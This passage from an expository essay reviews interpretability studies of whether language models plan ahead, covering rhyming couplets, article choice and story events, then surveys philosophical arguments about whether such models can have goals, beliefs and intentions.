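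All five models usually wrote "a" where it was correct, but the two smallest wrote "a" every time. Only the 14-billion-parameter model also got more than 80% of the "an" cases right. In a similar test about how many dogs were left, smaller models could work out that the answer was 1 but did not use it in time to choose the verb, so they wrote "there are 1 dog".

In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" were active at "is", the last word of the prompt. They activated features for saying "an", which raised the logit of "an". When the researchers set the "accountant" features and their counterparts in other prompts to zero, the model did worse on the "an" cases. Multiplying such features by five corrected many of the cases that models had got wrong, including the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. Neither change had much effect on the "a" cases, where a model can be right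 without knowing the noun.

The researchers also tested a simpler explanation, that the vector an "accountant" feature writes happens to point slightly towards "an" in the unembedding, with no intermediate step. They amplified the planning features while holding all other features fixed. The effect became much weaker, and the change now hurt as often as it helped, so the features for saying "an" do matter. Hanna and Ameisen also argue that the model isn't just treating "an accountant" as a single long word, because the same thing happens with "is 1", which is implausible as a stored unit.

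The models prepared much less when writing couplets. The 14-billion-parameter model completed about 60% of them with a correct rhyme. According to the attribution graphs, it wrote most of the second line with little preparation. As the line neared its end, features that track this made attention heads attend to the end of the first line and retrieve the sound to match.

To test for forward planning, the researchers steered models towards a new rhyme by weakening the rhyme features at the end of the first line and adding those of another couplet. The larger models produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time. To test for backward planning, the researchers removed the last word from lines written with and without this steering, and had the model complete both kinds while steering it towards the new rhyme. If the model had written the steered lines to suit the new rhyme, it should have produced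 that rhyme more often when completing them. It produced the rhyme about equally often with both kinds of line.

In a few couplets, a feature for a word was active shortly before the model wrote it, such as a feature for "night" before "in the night". When the team added such features to children's stories, larger models more often wrote a whole phrase that fitted the word. This is backward planning over a few words instead of a line.

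Hanna and Ameisen suggest one reason backward planning develops late. During training, a model reads existing text. If it fails to predict "an" before "accountant", the text supplies "an" anyway, and the model can still predict "accountant" correctly. A model that trains on its own output has to continue from its mistakes, so such training may reward preparation more.

### The line break in Gemma-3-27B

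In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) studied where a model holds information about a rhyme during the forward pass and whether that information moves. They tested 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. For each model, they compared the information that probes could detect with the information the model used.

Researchers trained probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the word that would end the second line. In the largest model of each family, probes predicted this word much better from the line break than from the first word of the second line, and this advantage generally grew with model size. In Gemma-3, it rose from 11 percentage points at one billion parameters to 38 at 27 billion. The final word came an average of eight tokens after the line break. In ordinary text, probes for a token eight places ahead did no better than guessing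 from word frequencies.

Ma and Rui then used activation patching. For example, they took the vector at one position in a first line ending in "fear", put it into a run where the line ended in "fright" instead, and counted how often the second line now rhymed with "fear". The table shows the results of replacing the vectors in all layers at once.

| Model | New rhyme after patching the rhyme word | New rhyme after patching the line break |
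|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B used the information at the line break. The other 13 models, including those not in the table, took the rhyme from the rhyme word, though probes could detect the coming rhyme at the line break in several of them.

Patching one layer at a time in Gemma-3-27B, which has 62 layers, showed that control of the rhyme moves from the rhyme word to the line break. In early layers, patching the rhyme word redirected the rhyme and patching the line break did nothing. Around layer 30, the effect at the rhyme word dropped sharply, and the effect at the line break rose to a peak of 63% at layer 33. By then, the line break held the information that later positions used.

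To find out what moves the information, the researchers ranked attention heads by how strongly each attended from the line break to the rhyme word. The top three put at least 95% of their attention weight on that word. Patching any single head had no measurable effect, and patching the top three together had almost none. Patching five heads, all in layers 28 and 30, redirected 46% of the rhymes.

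This test could include information that the heads had picked up from elsewhere, so Ma and Rui added a stricter one. They changed only the rhyme word, recorded the five heads' outputs at the line break, and inserted just those outputs into an otherwise unchanged run. The new rhyme appeared in 57% of completions, compared with 63% when they replaced the whole vector at the best layer. Neither patching randomly chosen heads nor patching the MLPs at the line break had any effect.

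These patching results come from only five pairs of prompts, with 20 completions each. At layer 33 the success rate ranged from 40% to 90% between pairs, and the 95% confidence interval for the average runs from 48% to 78%. The estimate of 90% for the five heads is uncertain for the same reason. The evidence for the move itself is stronger, because steering with ten groups of rhymes and many more prompts gave the same pattern. In Gemma-3-27B, steering at the line break between layers 30 and 40 produced the intended rhyme in 85 to 95% of cases, while in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B it had no clear effect.

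The Gemma result is weaker evidence of planning than the Haiku couplet in one respect. Ma and Rui showed that information about the required sound moves to the line break, whereas Lindsey and colleagues found features there for particular words. Gemma-3-27B may store the sound that rhymes with "fright" without storing a specific word such as "night" or "light". Ma and Rui also measured only the final rhyme, so their study does not test whether the preceding words led up to that rhyme.

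### Why the studies disagree

In *What's the Plan?* (January 2026), Maar, Paperno and colleagues tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and drew a much broader conclusion, that planning of this kind is universal, even in the smallest models. For each pair of rhymes, such as "-ing" and "-ight", they averaged a model's activations over many first lines with each ending, then used the difference between the two averages to steer the model. One continuation was "Soaring above where true joy will sing" without steering, and "Soaring above bathed in a golden light" with steering towards "-ight".

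Steering at the last word of the first line worked in all the models. Maar and colleagues count this as forward planning, but it does not show whether the model chose its rhyme early or only at the end of the second line. The steered word is part of the prompt, and even a model that improvises has to look up which sound to match when it reaches the rhyme. Changing the vector at that word changes what the model retrieves.

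The two studies largely agree about the line break, which is more informative. Maar and colleagues found a pronounced effect there only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. Ma and Rui did not test Gemma2. Size alone cannot explain which models use the line break, since Gemma2 9B responded there and the larger Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-70B did not.

The studies also test for backward planning differently. Maar and colleagues removed the first line of a couplet and the last word of the second, then had the model complete what was left. In every model, the new last word belonged to the original rhyme group more often than expected by chance, so the remaining words had made the rhyme more likely. This could happen even if the model made no plan at the start of the line, because the last few words, such as "in the", might be enough to make the rhyme more likely. Topic could also contribute, since a poem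 about the moon is likely to use "light" or "night" anyway. Hanna and Ameisen's test is harder to pass because a line written for a new rhyme must suit that rhyme better than the original line does.

Maar and colleagues' circuit analysis also suggests that the model uses the rhyme late. In Gemma2 9B, two attention heads read the rhyme word and the line break from every position in the second line, but mostly affected the output near the end of that line. In four examples, changing only these two heads reproduced 59 to 93% of the effect of steering.

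*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) used an even stricter test. The model must have a feature that promotes a particular future word, and suppressing that feature must change the next token, change at least one later token, and remove the future word from the output. Gemma-2-2B completed the carrot couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", but none of its features passed the test. The features for "habit" affected the output only at the last word.

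The same model did pass on some programming tasks. In one, it had to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which Python writes as `x[1]`. A feature for "1" was active before the model wrote the comma that introduces the sorting rule. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket instead and the program failed its test. On other programming tasks, and even on other tokens of the same task, the model improvised.

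| Study | What counts as planning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Maar and colleagues | Steering at the end of the first line changes the rhyme, and the second line makes its rhyme more likely than chance | Present in all 23 models |
| Ma and Rui | Replacing the vector at the line break redirects the rhyme | Present in 1 of 14 models |
| Hanna and Ameisen | A representation causes both a later word and the words leading up to it | Clear for "an" in the 14B model, weak on couplets |
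| Nainani and colleagues | Suppressing a feature for a future word changes the next tokens and removes that word | Absent on the carrot couplet, present in some code |

In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) tried to reproduce the Haiku result in four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. When Jacopin added a feature for a new rhyme word at the line break, the models tended to write that word immediately. In one set of tests on Gemma 2 2B, the added word came first in the line in 703 of 720 samples, and the line still ended on its usual rhymes. Simply counting the lines that ended in the new rhyme group would have been misleading, because some lines just repeated the added word at the end.

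Jacopin also replaced the whole vector at the line break, in every layer of Gemma 2 2B, with one from a poem that differed only in the word to be rhymed. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement, a difference within the range of chance. The two vectors differed, so the vector at the line break contained information about the rhyme word that the model did not use for the rhyme. This matches what Ma and Rui found in small models. Jacopin describes the Haiku mechanism as "not recovered" rather than refuted, since Haiku is probably far larger and the method for finding features differed.

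Jacopin also criticises the 23-model study. Maar and colleagues multiplied every steering vector by 1.5, but the vectors differ greatly in length. Jacopin measured a length of 4 for a Llama model with one billion parameters and 116 for a Gemma model with two billion. The same multiplier produces a much larger vector in some models than in others, which makes it risky to compare how strongly they plan.

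### Newer models and longer plans

Claude 3.5 Haiku dates from October 2024, and the open models in these experiments have at most 70 billion parameters, so the results are a poor guide to how much the strongest models of late 2026 prepare. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether somewhat newer open models, including Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma-4-31B, prepare much further ahead.

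Four models wrote 500 stories each. Another language model divided the stories into events and labelled each event by whether something changed within a character, between characters or in the outside world. At the end of each event, the researchers used probes to predict the labels of later ones. In all four models, the probes beat the base rates for at least four events ahead.

Someone who had read the story so far could also make such predictions, so the team trained a second set of predictors on vector summaries of the text from a separate model. The probes beat these predictors only for the next event. For later events, there was no sign that the model's activations contained more about the plot than the summaries did.

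The researchers also steered two of the models towards or away from events that change relationships between characters. In OLMo-3.1-32B, strong steering shifted the share of such events in the intended direction but made the writing somewhat worse. In Gemma-4-31B, the same method did not work in a small trial, although that model's upcoming events were the easiest to decode. As in the couplets, success at decoding upcoming text did not predict success at changing it. Even the OLMo result is not evidence of a stored plot, because the team steered at every token. A constant push towards scenes about relationships would have the same effect on a model that made up each event as it went along.

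## The case that the mechanism leaves no room for intentions

Some philosophers and computer scientists argue that the way language models work rules out intentions, so no experiment on rhymes could reveal one. Researchers who test models for planning assume, by contrast, that a model could have a plan.

*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two strategies for denying that language models have mental states. The first is to point to behaviour that generalises badly. If a student passes one teacher's arithmetic tests but scores no better than chance on another's, the student has probably memorised the answers, and a model that fails when the wording of a problem changes may have done the same. The second is to cite how training or computation produces the output, and to conclude either that mental terms are redundant, because a simpler explanation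 is enough, or that they cannot apply at all.

Bad generalisation is often weaker evidence than it looks, because a system can have an ability and still fail to show it. Models have had trouble counting the r's in "strawberry", for example, but a model may receive the word as "str", "aw" and "berry", without direct access to the letters. Attention can cause similar failures, as when dilution makes a model miss the right document in a very large collection. People have blind spots too, and many answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although the ark was Noah's. Still, researchers can test the claims this strategy relies on. The arguments from the mechanism are broader, since they are meant to hold however well a model performs.

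### Predicting the next token

*Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) gave an early version of the best-known argument. The argument concerns the bare model, not the chatbot or other system that developers build around it.

1. At a fundamental level, all a bare model does is predict sequences of tokens.
2. Predicting which words are likely is not judging whether they are true, and the model has no access to anything outside the text against which to check them.
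3. Having beliefs in the full sense requires the capacity to distinguish truth from falsehood.
4. Therefore a bare model does not really believe or know anything.

For the model, "Neil Armstrong" is a likely continuation of a question about the Moon, just as "little star" is a likely continuation of "Twinkle twinkle", even though only the first is a true answer to a question. Shanahan makes a related argument that a simple chatbot lacks communicative intent. Someone who tells a friend that Burundi is south of Rwanda means to inform her and has some idea of what she already knows, whereas the chatbot, in Shanahan's view, does not even know that a person is asking.

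Some readers took this to mean that a model is *just* a next-token predictor and therefore cannot have beliefs. Shanahan (2024) rejects that reading in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, saying that his point was about when the word "belief" is appropriate. Its original use is for creatures that can walk over to a pot, see whether it is full of water and change what they say. The word becomes more fitting as developers add cameras, tools and robot bodies to a model.

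The stronger claim, that a language model is just a next-token predictor, is still common. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) challenge it in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*. Everything in a model is arithmetic, so by the same reasoning it is just a number cruncher and does not predict words at all. The usual reply is that training shaped the arithmetic to predict words, but post-training then shapes it to answer questions and give advice. Grzankowski and colleagues compare this with Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy once its maker started developing it as one.

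This reply shows that "next-token predictor" is an incomplete account of what a chatbot is for, but not that the chatbot has aims of its own, since Play-Doh also has a function and has no aims. A training objective need not become a goal of the model, so to find out whether a model has goals, we have to look at the computation it has learned.

Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues argue that an explanation makes mental terms redundant only if it meets two conditions. It must compete with the mental explanation, so that accepting one means rejecting the other, and it must be the better of the two. It is doubtful that the next-token explanation meets either condition. Most people accept both thirst and nerve-cell activity as explanations of why someone reaches for a glass. Similarly, a model could predict the token after "2 + 2 =" by doing the arithmetic, in which case it would be both predicting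 and calculating.

The explanation is also uninformative, because it fits any output. It is equally true of a model that has memorised "Austin" as the answer to the Dallas prompt and of one that first works out that Dallas is in Texas. But only the second would change its answer if researchers replaced its "Texas" features.

The argument doesn't depend on any fact about attention. It applies equally to a model without layers, which predicts from the current token alone, and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which activated features for "rabbit" before writing the line that ended with that word. It would also apply to people, because the neurons involved in every human decision fire only when their inputs are strong enough.

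The two explanations do compete in some cases. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues think reports of conscious experience are one, because the training text contains many such reports and a model could reproduce them without having any experience. The same reasoning applies to a chatbot that writes "I intend to help you". Its training on human text can explain the sentence whether or not it has an intention, so such statements are poor evidence of intentions. Grzankowski and colleagues conclude that we can sometimes ascribe beliefs and desires to models, in undemanding senses of these words, but they are much more cautious about consciousness.

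"It only predicts" is also a poor description of systems that act. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) accepts that current models are next-token predictors at the level of mechanism. But if a program carries out the commands a model writes and adds the results to the text, predicting tokens can amount to following a policy, a rule for choosing actions based on observations. One such system, GeneGPT, could query genetics databases and scored 0.83 on a set of genomics questions, while models without tools scored between 0 and 0.44. Following a policy does not require a goal in the sense used here, and even a thermostat follows a policy. But the example shows that we learn little about what a system can do from the fact that it outputs tokens.

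Predicting text may require information about the writer's intentions. Andreas (2022) argues in *Language Models as Agent Models* that models sometimes infer partial representations of a writer's beliefs, desires and intentions because these help predict how the text continues. Such representations count against the claim that a system trained on prediction cannot contain anything like an intention, although representing someone else's intention is not the same as having one.

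### Sampling and choosing

Keshet's *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) is mainly about moral responsibility, but its argument also bears on intentions because it depends on what it takes to make a commitment.

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can commit itself to what it does.
2. Such an agent needs intrinsic intentionality and the capacity to regard its actions as its own.
3. This kind of agency is free will in the sense relevant to responsibility.
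4. Transformer-based systems have neither intrinsic intentionality nor that capacity.
5. Therefore they are not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

In philosophy, intentionality means being about something, and beliefs and perceptions have it as well as intentions. It is intrinsic if it doesn't depend on an outside interpreter. A person who thinks there is a dog in the yard when there is none is mistaken. A thermometer that shows 22°C in a freezing room is broken rather than mistaken, and its display is about temperature only because people use it that way.

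Keshet supports the fourth premise by arguing that sampling a token involves no deliberation, no evaluation of alternatives and no commitment to the result.

Greedy decoding is a useful test of this point because it always takes the most probable token, without randomness. Keshet lists it as one of the sampling strategies and does not treat it as any closer to choosing, so randomness cannot be what stops a model from choosing. Keshet also says that free will is not randomness and does not depend on it.

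Noise does not prevent people from choosing either. Suppose someone has equally good reasons to take the train and the bus, and random activity in a few neurons settles which one they take. We would normally still say that this person chose. Something similar happens in speech. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, by Matthew Stone and Una Stojnić, describes psychological models in which a concept activates several related words and the speaker says the most active one. Sometimes that is the wrong word, and the speaker says "tennis bat" instead of "tennis racket". The slip shows that having an intention and selecting a word are different steps, not that the speaker had no intention.

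The same distinction applies to a language model. The program draws a token only after the forward pass is complete. If a model has anything like an intention, it has to be in the vectors that shape the probabilities, so we cannot determine whether it is there from how the program draws tokens.

The fourth premise must therefore rest on Keshet's other claims, that models do not respond to reasons and do not treat their outputs as their own. These claims are supported partly by the example that a model may write that people ought to keep promises and later justify breaking them, without being able to reconcile the two. This argument appeals to bad generalisation, and whether it is correct depends on how particular models behave. People also contradict themselves, though they can often notice and respond when someone points it out.

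Keshet also says that sampling plays no part in training. This is true of pretraining on existing text, but in reinforcement learning a model samples its own answers, and training makes the better-rated ones more likely. Training can therefore favour computations that use what the model itself has written.

The attention formula does not settle whether a model treats its earlier words as its own. A head can read vectors at the model's earlier tokens, and it uses the same matrices for these as for the user's words. Training might still teach the model to distinguish the two and to stand by what it wrote. Similarly, the equations for a single neuron do not show whether a person stands by a promise. Whether anything in a chatbot lasts long enough to hold a commitment is a separate question.

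### Borrowed meaning

The claim that models lack intrinsic intentionality rests on an older argument. The claim bears on intentions because an intention has to be about something. For example, a person who intends to reach the river bank must have some state that is about the bank.

1. A model trained only on text has access only to relations between tokens.
2. Relations between tokens do not determine what the tokens are about.
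3. Therefore the model's outputs are about things only because people interpret them that way.

Keshet bases this on the symbol grounding problem, which Stevan Harnad formulated in 1990. The problem is how symbols in a closed system could have meaning without an outside interpreter. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) describes a thought experiment by Bender and Koller about the same difficulty. A very intelligent octopus intercepts messages between two stranded people, learns to predict them and eventually impersonates one of the two. It can keep up a plausible conversation but fails when a good answer depends on circumstances it cannot observe.

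Attention fits the first premise well, because each score compares vectors that the model computed from tokens, and heads receive no input directly from the world. But most neurons in a brain also receive signals only from other neurons. If this alone ruled out aboutness, human thoughts would not be about anything either. The brain differs in that eyes, ears and hands connect it to the things it thinks about. The argument therefore depends on how a system is connected to the world, which the attention mechanism does not determine.

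Many current models also take images or sound as input, so the first premise does not describe them. Keshet replies that text still tends to dominate in such models, which often describe things that are not in the picture. This is reason to doubt how well they use images, but it does not show that they have no connection to what the images depict.

One reply is that text itself provides a causal connection. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, discuss Mandelkern and Linzen's version. Suppose Lucy's only belief about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano is that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, which she read on an unreliable website. The proof was Gödel's, so she says something false when she repeats the claim. She is still referring to Peano, because the name reached her through people who used it for him. Mandelkern and Linzen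 argue that a model's training text likewise consists of words with a history of meaningful use. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) adds that the way people refer to things leaves traces in the relations between words, which training can turn into stable numerical relations inside a model.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that causes are everywhere, and not every effect represents its cause. A footprint has a cause but does not intend anything. The causal reply therefore needs an account of what makes an internal state a representation.

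On functional accounts, a state represents something, roughly, if its function is to carry information about that thing for the rest of the system. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) combine this kind of theory with the causal reply. They argue that some language models have the right causal history for intrinsic meaning, particularly models further trained on human feedback. In their view, a body or a camera is neither necessary nor sufficient for such meaning.

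Human feedback might matter because, if raters reward an answer for being true, training favours internal states that track the facts and not only the wording of texts. But Stone and Stojnić cite research in which raters often preferred convincing answers that supported a user's mistake.

According to Freire and colleagues, Grindrod gives another functional reply, based on the philosopher Ruth Millikan's theory of language. On this view, if a model produces words by using a mapping between its internal states and states of the world, the words are about those states. Freire and colleagues point out that this doesn't show that the model performs the mapping intentionally. The functional reply can therefore remove one obstacle to attributing intentions to a model, but it doesn't show that the model has any.

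Piantadosi and Hill instead deny the second premise for at least some words, which they think can get their meaning from their role in reasoning. Anyone who uses "and" correctly can infer "it is raining" from "it is raining and cold", and a model can follow this pattern without contact with rain. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that an electronic circuit can follow the same pattern, with "high voltage" and "low voltage" in place of "true" and "false", so the pattern is about truth only if the parts joined by "and" already mean something. This objection is reasonable for "and" in isolation, but it doesn't settle whether a much larger network of relations, with causal links to the world, could give meaning to all its parts together.

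### Intentions behind literal meaning

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's own argument starts from the meaning of sentences.

1. An output has a literal meaning only if its producer has certain kinds of intentions.
2. Language models cannot plausibly have intentions of those kinds.
3. Therefore the outputs of language models have no literal meaning.

The intentions they require are communicative. The speaker must intend to express a particular thought or refer to a particular thing, in line with the conventions of a language. This intention can be implicit, so the speaker need not be able to put it into words. It is enough for the speaker to have a thought that explains the utterance.

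Hattiangadi and Schoubye defend the first premise with cases in which the words alone do not settle what someone has said. Suppose Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for the flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat. They think most people would judge what she said to be false. The words and the situation favour the reading on which it is true, so her intention must fix the meaning. They extend the point to all words, because marks and sounds mean nothing by themselves and could belong to infinitely many possible languages. "Boot" can mean part of a car in British English but not in Canadian English.

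Stone and Stojnić reject the first premise, even for people. Suppose a doctor means to text a child, "Don't forget the test at 4pm", but sends the message to a nurse, who then tests a patient at four. The doctor did not intend to tell the nurse anything, but it would be strange to call the message meaningless. Someone who means to say "cats" but says "rats belong to the cat family" by a slip of the tongue has said something false. On their account, a word's meaning depends on which item the speaker's language system selected and on that item's history. This can also explain Sita's case, since she selected the word for the animal.

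If Stone and Stojnić are right, a chatbot's sentences can be meaningful without an intention behind them. That would defeat the argument that the outputs are meaningless, but it would also mean we cannot infer intentions from meaningful output. The second premise matters more for the question of goals and intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye give several reasons for it, and some of them conflict with what we know about attention.

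They write that "bat" receives the same vector whether it means the animal or the sports equipment. This is true of the embedding, but attention changes the vector in later layers, as it did for "bank" in GPT-2 Small, and this affects which words the model predicts. A model can also have information about a word before writing it, as when features for "accountant" led a Qwen-3 model to write "an".

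They also argue that splitting text into tokens destroys information about which units have meaning. But attention can recover whole words from their pieces, as the word-copying heads in Llama 2 7B show.

These findings matter because Hattiangadi and Schoubye require fairly little for an implicit intention, only an internal representation of the content that explains the words. The experiments found internal states that distinguish contents and cause particular words. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could still deny that these states are about accountants or river banks, but they would then be relying on the argument about borrowed meaning again.

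They also argue that training rewards only the prediction of tokens, so any implicit intention would be an intention to predict the missing token. This assumes that the training objective is the only goal a model could have. Stone and Stojnić also argue from the training objective that chatbots may well lack communicative intentions. They say a score for suitable text need not favour any particular message, and might, for example, reward beginning with "Yes" whatever comes next. They add that an intention rules out some later options, whereas always picking the highest-scoring text does not. But a trained model does not compute the training score as it writes. Whether it settles on something and sticks to it depends on what it has learned.

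Hattiangadi and Schoubye also contrast sampling with the way Sita answers a question about the subway. She may hesitate between several wordings of the same thought, whereas a model samples from tokens that may lead to different and even contradictory answers. This is a better argument than one from randomness alone, because it concerns whether the varied answers express a stable content. Researchers could test it by sampling many answers and checking whether their content agrees. The result would probably differ between models and questions, so it cannot support a claim about all language models.

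Their strongest argument is a thought experiment about a community whose language has the same sentences as English, in the same proportions, but with completely different meanings. A model trained on this community's texts would end up with the same parameters and produce the same outputs as one trained on English. Nothing inside the model would show which language it was using, so its outputs do not depend on what the words mean.

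This is correct about the mechanism, since attention weights and MLPs depend on the training text, which would be the same. But a brain that received the same nerve signals from a different world would also develop the same connections. Many philosophers conclude from such cases that what a thought is about depends partly on the thinker's surroundings and history, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept this view of reference for human speakers. If people with identical brains can think about different things in different worlds, identical parameters alone do not show that a model's states are about nothing.

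## The case for attributing goals and intentions

We need a positive reason to attribute goals and intentions to a model, even if nothing in the attention mechanism rules them out. Philosophers disagree about what kind of reason would be enough. Interpretationists think a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them explains its behaviour well. Representationalists think it also needs internal states that carry information and guide its behaviour.

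Suppose a chatbot keeps steering a story about a rowing boat towards a rescue, whatever the user adds. For an interpretationist, this pattern could be enough to say that the chatbot wants the story to end in a rescue. A representationalist would also look for a state in the model that represents the rescue and pushes the text towards it. Defining a goal as a state inside the system assumes the representationalist view.

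### Judging by behaviour

Interpretationism owes much to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who described three ways of predicting what a system will do (summarised in Frankish, 2024, *What are large language models doing?*). From the physical stance, we calculate its behaviour from the laws of physics, which is infeasible for something as complicated as a chess computer. From the design stance, we expect the computer to do what its makers built it to do, but that only lets us predict that it will play chess. From the intentional stance, we predict its moves by considering which piece it wants to capture and what it believes we will do next. For Dennett, a system really has the beliefs and desires we attribute to it if this last method predicts its behaviour reliably and the other two can't feasibly match it.

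Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, set three tests for an explanation that attributes goals or intentions. It has to predict accurately, apply in a wide range of circumstances and be easy to use. "The apple fell because it wanted to reach the ground" is easy to use but predicts almost nothing, since we cannot tell independently when an apple has this desire. "She bought a coffee because she wanted one" also predicts that she will not want more after drinking a lot of coffee but may want another tomorrow. Atomic physics would predict her behaviour more accurately, but nobody could do the calculation.

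Lederman and Mahowald think there is a case for treating language models like the customer. If we tell a model that Lu is a professor of French history, its answers may describe Lu as doing research, holding office hours and reading French. A full explanation would involve the training data and a huge number of parameters, but "the model believes that Lu is a professor of French history" predicts most of these answers. Invented facts can fit the pattern too, since a model that wrongly places Lu at Harvard will probably also give Lu an office in Cambridge. If the model's answers about Lu constantly contradicted each other, the explanation would fail. If this happened on every subject, interpretationists would conclude that the model has no beliefs.

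These examples are about beliefs, but interpretationists cannot attribute beliefs without also attributing desires. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) quotes the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who defined belief and desire in terms of each other. Roughly, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. To believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it were true. A model therefore counts as having either only if its actions promote some outcome.

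Lederman and Mahowald also give an argument specifically about intentions, based on names that models invent, such as "Marion Starlight" for the French revolutionary Robespierre. The name cannot get its reference from the training text, because nobody used it for Robespierre there. On a standard theory, someone who introduces a name must intend it to refer to a particular person or thing. So if "Marion Starlight" does refer to Robespierre, that is some evidence that the model had such an intention. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also think that meaning requires intentions, but they argue that models lack intentions and that their words therefore lack meaning. The argument from names is therefore only as strong as our confidence that the new name means something. It also will not persuade anyone who, like Stone and Stojnić, thinks that words can have meaning without a matching intention.

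A common objection to interpretationism is that it attributes mental states to too many systems. DeVita makes this objection about artificial systems in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*. According to *AI Wellbeing* (2025), all viable interpretationist theories imply that language agents, programs that use a language model to plan and act, have beliefs and desires. Many of these theories imply the same about simpler systems that produce no language. Lederman and Mahowald accept that very simple creatures may have beliefs and desires, but stress that having them does not make a system conscious or intelligent.

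On this view, though, "the model has a goal" means only that a certain pattern in its behaviour is useful for prediction. Showing that the model will pursue the same outcome in a new setting, or keep pursuing it when something gets in the way, requires separate evidence.

List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, gives the intentional stance a more modest role, taking the success of intentional explanations as evidence that a system is an agent rather than as what makes it one. List agrees with Levinstein and Herrmann that whether AI systems have beliefs is "largely an empirical matter", and extends the point to other stable mental states. Even if training rewards only good predictions, internal states that work as beliefs might help a model predict well.

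### Many beliefs and one desire

Frankish takes an intermediate position. He adopts Dennett's approach because it gives language models the benefit of the doubt, but finds that it supports attributing far fewer desires than beliefs to them.

Frankish asked ChatGPT where the novelist Balzac got married, and it answered Berdychiv, in Ukraine. It then said that Balzac was not in Rome on his wedding day, that his bride was also in Berdychiv, and that a fan wanting to visit the town where he married should go there. Frankish thinks we could have predicted these answers only by attributing to ChatGPT the belief that Balzac married in Berdychiv, and by this standard it has millions of beliefs.

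On Dennett's approach, we should attribute to a system the desires it ought to have given its needs. People inform and warn each other because they depend on cooperation. A language model has no needs that informing, advising or comforting someone would meet, so Frankish sees no reason to attribute those desires to it. He attributes just one basic desire, to play what he calls the chat game. The player receives text from an unknown source and must give replies that are informative, truthful, relevant and clear by human standards. In his words, language models are "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt", meaning that they have plenty of beliefs but hardly any desires.

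Frankish does not attribute to the model a desire to predict the next word. He argues that to predict anything from that desire, we would also need to attribute detailed beliefs about exact sequences of words, and those attributions would be no more useful than knowing how the model was trained.

The appeal to needs is the weakest part of this account. A chess computer has no needs either, but Frankish attributes to it a desire to play chess because doing so helps predict its moves. If predictive value justifies that attribution, it should also decide whether a model has richer desires. Frankish says we attribute more desires to people because what they say is connected to so much else they do. This clearly distinguishes people from the chatbots he was writing about, but less clearly from a program that edits files and runs tests. We can predict such a program's next step much better by assuming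 that it wants the tests to pass than by assuming that it wants to play the chat game. Frankish could treat the desire to pass the tests as a means of playing the game, but then the desire to play adds little to the explanation.

### Judging by internal states

Goldstein and Levinstein begin by surveying theories of representation. Depending on the theory, an internal state represents something if it carries information about that thing, causes behaviour, supports familiar patterns of reasoning, has a matching structure or results from a process of selection. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models satisfy all these conditions.

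Their main example is a small transformer trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without the rules or a picture of the board. Using its activations, probes classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%. Othello has four possible opening moves. The model played just as well in games that began with an opening move left out of its training, so it had not simply memorised games.

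This is good evidence that the model represents the board, but not that it wants anything. It learned to continue lists of moves, and a model could do that without preferring to win. For a representationalist, a desire must represent something and push the system towards it. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) gives a version of this requirement, in which a desire must have a content, such as winning the game, must cause behaviour, and must dispose the system to act in ways that would make the content true if the system's beliefs were correct.

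Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether language models meet such requirements. The best evidence that they do comes from coding agents, which split a large task into smaller ones, write code, run tests and try something else when a plan fails. Many write out a plan and then follow it. A natural explanation is that the agent has beliefs about the state of the code, wants to give users what they asked for and intends to carry out its current plan.

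Against this, Goldstein and Levinstein note that the user sets the agent's goal and that a new session usually starts without memories of the last one. The agent's behaviour also reflects pretraining, post-training, general instructions and the user's request, with no clear order of priority among them. The user's role seems the weakest of these objections, since a taxi driver who goes to the airport because a passenger asked still intends to go there. The lack of a clear order of priority is more serious, because a collection of separate tendencies might produce the same behaviour without any common aim.

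Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability potentially the most serious threat to this case. A small change in the wording of a prompt can change what a model does, which makes it hard to see its behaviour as different ways of pursuing one goal. One possible reply is that each conversation creates a separate agent, so an agent playing chess in one need not share the goals of an agent writing a poem in another. Another is that the model's different answers all serve one stable aim, such as pleasing the user, and that the model does not always say what it believes. They think both replies are worth developing, and call for research on how stable a model's strategies in games are when the prompt changes.

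Representationalists should find it easier than interpretationists to determine whether a model has beliefs or desires, because researchers can inspect everything inside a model. But being able to inspect the activations does not make it obvious what they represent. Instability is also a problem, because a state that guides behaviour under one wording but not another is a poor candidate for a belief or a desire.

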